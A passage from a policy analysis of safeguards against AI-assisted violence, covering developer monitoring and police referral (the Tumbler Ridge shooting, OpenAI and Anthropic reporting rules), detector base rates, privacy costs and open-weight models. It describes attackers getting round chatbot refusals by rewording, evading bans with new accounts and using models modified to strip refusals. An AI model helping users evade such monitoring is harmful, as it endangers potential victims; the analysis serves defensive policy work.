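Some safeguards work whichever AI model the attacker used, because a model can explain a process but the attacker still has to get the materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer, and sellers of certain chemicals can check both the order and the customer.

How much checking orders helps depends on what suppliers do when an order looks suspicious. Suppose nine of ten suppliers check their orders. If those nine only refuse suspicious orders, a patient attacker can keep trying suppliers until one doesn't check. If they also report the orders, an attacker who picks suppliers at random has a 90% chance of being reported on the first try.

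Somebody also has to act on reports of suspicious activity. Before Breivik's attacks in 2011, Norwegian customs gave his name to the security service because he had bought a small quantity of chemicals from a Polish supplier. The official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, found that the service did not follow this up in time.

Guards, barriers and better computer security lower *p* at the target they protect. An attacker who only wants money or a crowd can go elsewhere, as Enders and Sandler's embassy results suggest. But one with a grievance against a particular person or building is less likely to switch targets, so protecting that target may be more useful than the studies of substitution imply.

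Resilience means limiting the harm once an attack has happened, for example with vaccines, emergency medicine or backup copies of data. It is especially useful against attackers who can switch methods, because good emergency care saves lives whether the attacker uses a bomb, a gun or a vehicle. It can also deter attacks. A company that can restore its own computers has less reason to pay a ransom, which lowers a criminal's *G*, and a saboteur who wants a month of disruption gets less if the company recovers in a day.

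Governments can reduce *G* by responding to attacks in a measured way. CSIS notes that terrorists often try to provoke governments or communities into self-defeating responses. An attack meant to provoke an overreaction partly fails if the response is measured.

### Time as a chance for detection

Detecting an attack during its preparation does not depend on what the attacker fears, so it is one of the few safeguards that should work on a would-be martyr. As described earlier, many lone actors plan for months, and between a tenth and a little over half of them tell other people details of the plan, both of which make detection easier.

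Suppose each month of preparation carries a 5% chance that someone notices and stops the plot. A two-year plot then has a 71% chance of being stopped. If AI cuts the preparation to one year, that chance falls to 46%. Saving an attacker time can therefore be dangerous even if the finished weapon is no better.

Conversations with a chatbot can make up for some of this, because they leave a record that the developer can check.

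### The Tumbler Ridge account

The mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is the best-documented case in which a developer flagged an account before an attack. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and injured more than 25 others. The case is evidence about monitoring but not about ideologically motivated attackers, because the reported chats were about suicide, weapons and violence rather than a political or religious cause.

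OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that human reviewers then examined the account and the company banned it. The reviewers did not refer it to the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) reports that in dozens of conversations the shooter made violent plans or imagined mass shootings, sometimes as role-play, and did not stop when ChatGPT refused. 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same analysis, adds that about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some of them wanted to. Managers and lawyers decided against it, partly because they judged the chats to be fantasy and partly to protect privacy.

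Two days after the ban, the shooter logged in with another account and continued similar conversations for months. OpenAI connected the two accounts only after the attack. ChatGPT had tried to discourage the user in more than 2,000 messages and repeatedly suggested contacting a doctor or the emergency services.

The automated detector worked in this case. The refusals were not enough against somebody who kept rewording the question, and the ban set the shooter back two days. The decision that mattered was the human reviewers' choice not to alert the police. That choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because they had to tell this user apart from others who write violent fantasies and never hurt anyone. The South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon points out in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (2026) that nobody knows whether the police would have prevented the attack.

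The courts may decide what OpenAI should have done. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that victims and their families have sued the company, and that the province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn the police. Jeong notes that a company that looks for dangerous conversations may carry more responsibility than one that never looks, and that this creates an awkward incentive.

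### Current rules on telling the police

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff then read it in context. They dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time.

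OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it hasn't said how many led to charges, how many were mistaken, or how many users it was monitoring. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing these figures.

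Anthropic's rule leaves it more discretion. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to give personal data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its test for emergency police requests is narrower and requires danger of death or serious physical injury. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user on its own initiative, and objects that the company has published no threshold for doing so.

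One of these cases led to an arrest in Florida in September 2026. A woman allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's system flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers reported them. She later said she uses AI like a "diary".

ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) covers letters in which 21 American prosecutors ask AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police. OpenAI says it notifies them, but it wrote the standard for doing so and decides when a case meets it.

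### A hundred plotters among a billion users

Even a very good detector will mostly flag innocent people, because plotters are rare. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 plotters and about a million innocent users, so about one flag in 11,000 would be correct.

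For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 11 million. No realistic improvement in the software will achieve that, so developers review flagged accounts in stages. In the table below, each stage of human review keeps 90% of the plotters and clears 99% of the innocent users.

| Stage | Plotters remaining | Innocent users remaining | Share who are plotters |
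|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Automated flag | 90 | 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| First human review | 81 | 10,000 | 1 in 125 |
| Detailed investigation | 73 | 100 | 2 in 5 |

The company can afford this. If the first review takes five minutes per account, a million reviews take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 46 people. But investigators at the last stage will probably clear a smaller share of innocent people than the table shows, because the innocent people who reach that stage are those whose conversations look most like a plot. If investigators clear 90% of them instead of 99%, the company refers 1,000 innocent people along with the 73 plotters.

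Whether that is acceptable depends on what the plotters would have done. If they resembled the lone actors in the European database, each would kill 1.2 people on average, so stopping all 73 would save about 88 lives, but police would also visit or question 1,000 people who had done nothing. Many people would accept this if the visits were brief and polite, and fewer would if officers arrived armed. The case for referral is much stronger when the weapon could kill thousands.

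Staged review also misses some plotters. Of the 100, 27 get through, including 17 the detector had correctly flagged. Tumbler Ridge was a failure of this kind. A company that loosens its criteria after such a case will catch more plotters but also refer more innocent people, and the number of referrals alone can't show which increased more.

Searching a smaller group is a better way to improve the odds that a flag is correct. Suppose a million users have asked for detailed help with a dangerous weapon, and 90 of the 100 plotters are among them. The same detector, applied only to this group, flags 81 plotters and about 1,000 other people. About one flag in 13 is now correct, before any human review.

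### Belief, intent and privacy

Choosing the smaller group by belief would be a mistake. On Righetti's figures, about half a million American adults hold views that could justify causing an epidemic, but together they would attempt it only about once in ten years. A system that flagged these views would treat half a million people as suspects, though almost none of them would ever make an attempt.

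Reviewers get better evidence from what a person does than from what they believe. Reviewers have reason for concern when someone asks for help with a weapon, names a date, says they have bought a gun or keeps trying to get around refusals, whatever that person's beliefs. An angry opinion about a government or a religion is not such a reason. An attacker can also hide a belief more easily than a need for technical help.

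Actions can also mislead, because novelists, researchers and frightened people ask about weapons, and some users treat a chatbot as a private journal. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations about killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or had taken the exchange as fiction.

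Civil-liberties critics also object to companies deciding for themselves when to report users. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026) argues that "good faith" and "reasonably necessary" are standards the company applies to itself, and that a phrase like "serious harm" could mean something very different under a government that has criminalised protest or being gay. Court orders give people some protection against this, but a company can make a voluntary report without one. The objection is a good one, and it applies in every country where a developer has users.

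*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, reports the company's concern that frequent referrals to police could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. A mistaken visit might also escalate a grievance, as the crackdowns in Northern Ireland seem to have done.

Appeals give a little information about mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of the appeals. These bans were for all kinds of violations, not only violence. The figure is also a poor measure of error because the company judges its own decisions and some wrongly banned people never appeal. Someone the company reports to the police may not know there is a decision to appeal.

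CSIS recommends independent audits and judicial review for governments' AI-based counterterrorism systems, partly because officials may trust a computer's score too much. Developers could adopt similar protections by publishing their threshold for referral to the police, having outsiders check a sample of both dismissed and referred cases, and sending the police the whole conversation.

### What developers lose with open-weight models

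Almost everything in the last four sections requires the attacker to use a service that the developer runs. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no account to ban and no conversation to review. The developer also cannot rely on refusals, since the attacker can use a copy modified to remove them.

Such models are easy to find. On 26 May 2026, CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Most are presumably weak or variants of one another, but an attacker needs only one that is good enough.

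Monitoring may also push attackers towards open-weight models. Suppose the police catch 20% of plotters without help from developers, and 40% of those who use a monitored service. If 30 of 100 plotters switch to open-weight models to avoid monitoring, the police catch 34 instead of 40, which is still more than the 20 they would catch without monitoring.

Plotters who switch from monitored commercial models to open-weight ones are likely to be the careful ones. A trained unit like Boko Haram's could probably run its own model, so an assessor shouldn't count on monitoring to catch it. Less careful people may stay on commercial models. The Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to ChatGPT two days after OpenAI's ban, although other models were available. Monitoring therefore seems most useful against impulsive or isolated attackers, and it will become less useful against them if open-weight models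 become as convenient as commercial ones.

A developer considering an open-weight release should recalculate the risk without its own monitoring, bans and referrals. The remaining safeguards are whatever society does to control materials, protect targets, catch attackers through ordinary police work and recover from attacks.

### Safeguards by type of attacker

The ratings below are judgements based on the formula and evidence above. They describe how much each safeguard reduces the harm from that type of attacker, by deterring the attempt or making it fail.

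| Safeguard | Main term | Profit-seeker | Results-minded ideologue | Would-be martyr | Still works with an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution after an attack | *L* | Strong, if arrest is likely | Weak | Very weak | Yes |
| Refusals | *p*, *c* | Moderate | Moderate; weaker against persistence | Moderate; weaker against persistence | No, if modified |
| Identity checks alone | *c*, *L* | Strong against attacks that need many accounts | Weak | Very weak | No |
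| Tiered access | *p* | Strong against outsiders | Strong against outsiders, weak against insiders | Strong against outsiders, weak against insiders | No |
| Account bans alone | *c* | Moderate | Weak | Weak | No |
| Monitoring with police referral | *p*, *L* | Moderate | Moderate; weak against trained groups | Moderate, if police act before the attack | No |
| Checks on materials and DNA orders | *p*, *c* | Strong where the attack needs them | Strong where the attack needs them | Strong where the attack needs them | Yes |
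| Protection of targets | *p* | Moderate; may switch target | Moderate; depends on attachment to the target | Moderate; depends on attachment to the target | Yes |
| Recovery and emergency care | *G*, severity | Strong against extortion | Moderate | Moderate; limits harm but rarely deters | Yes |
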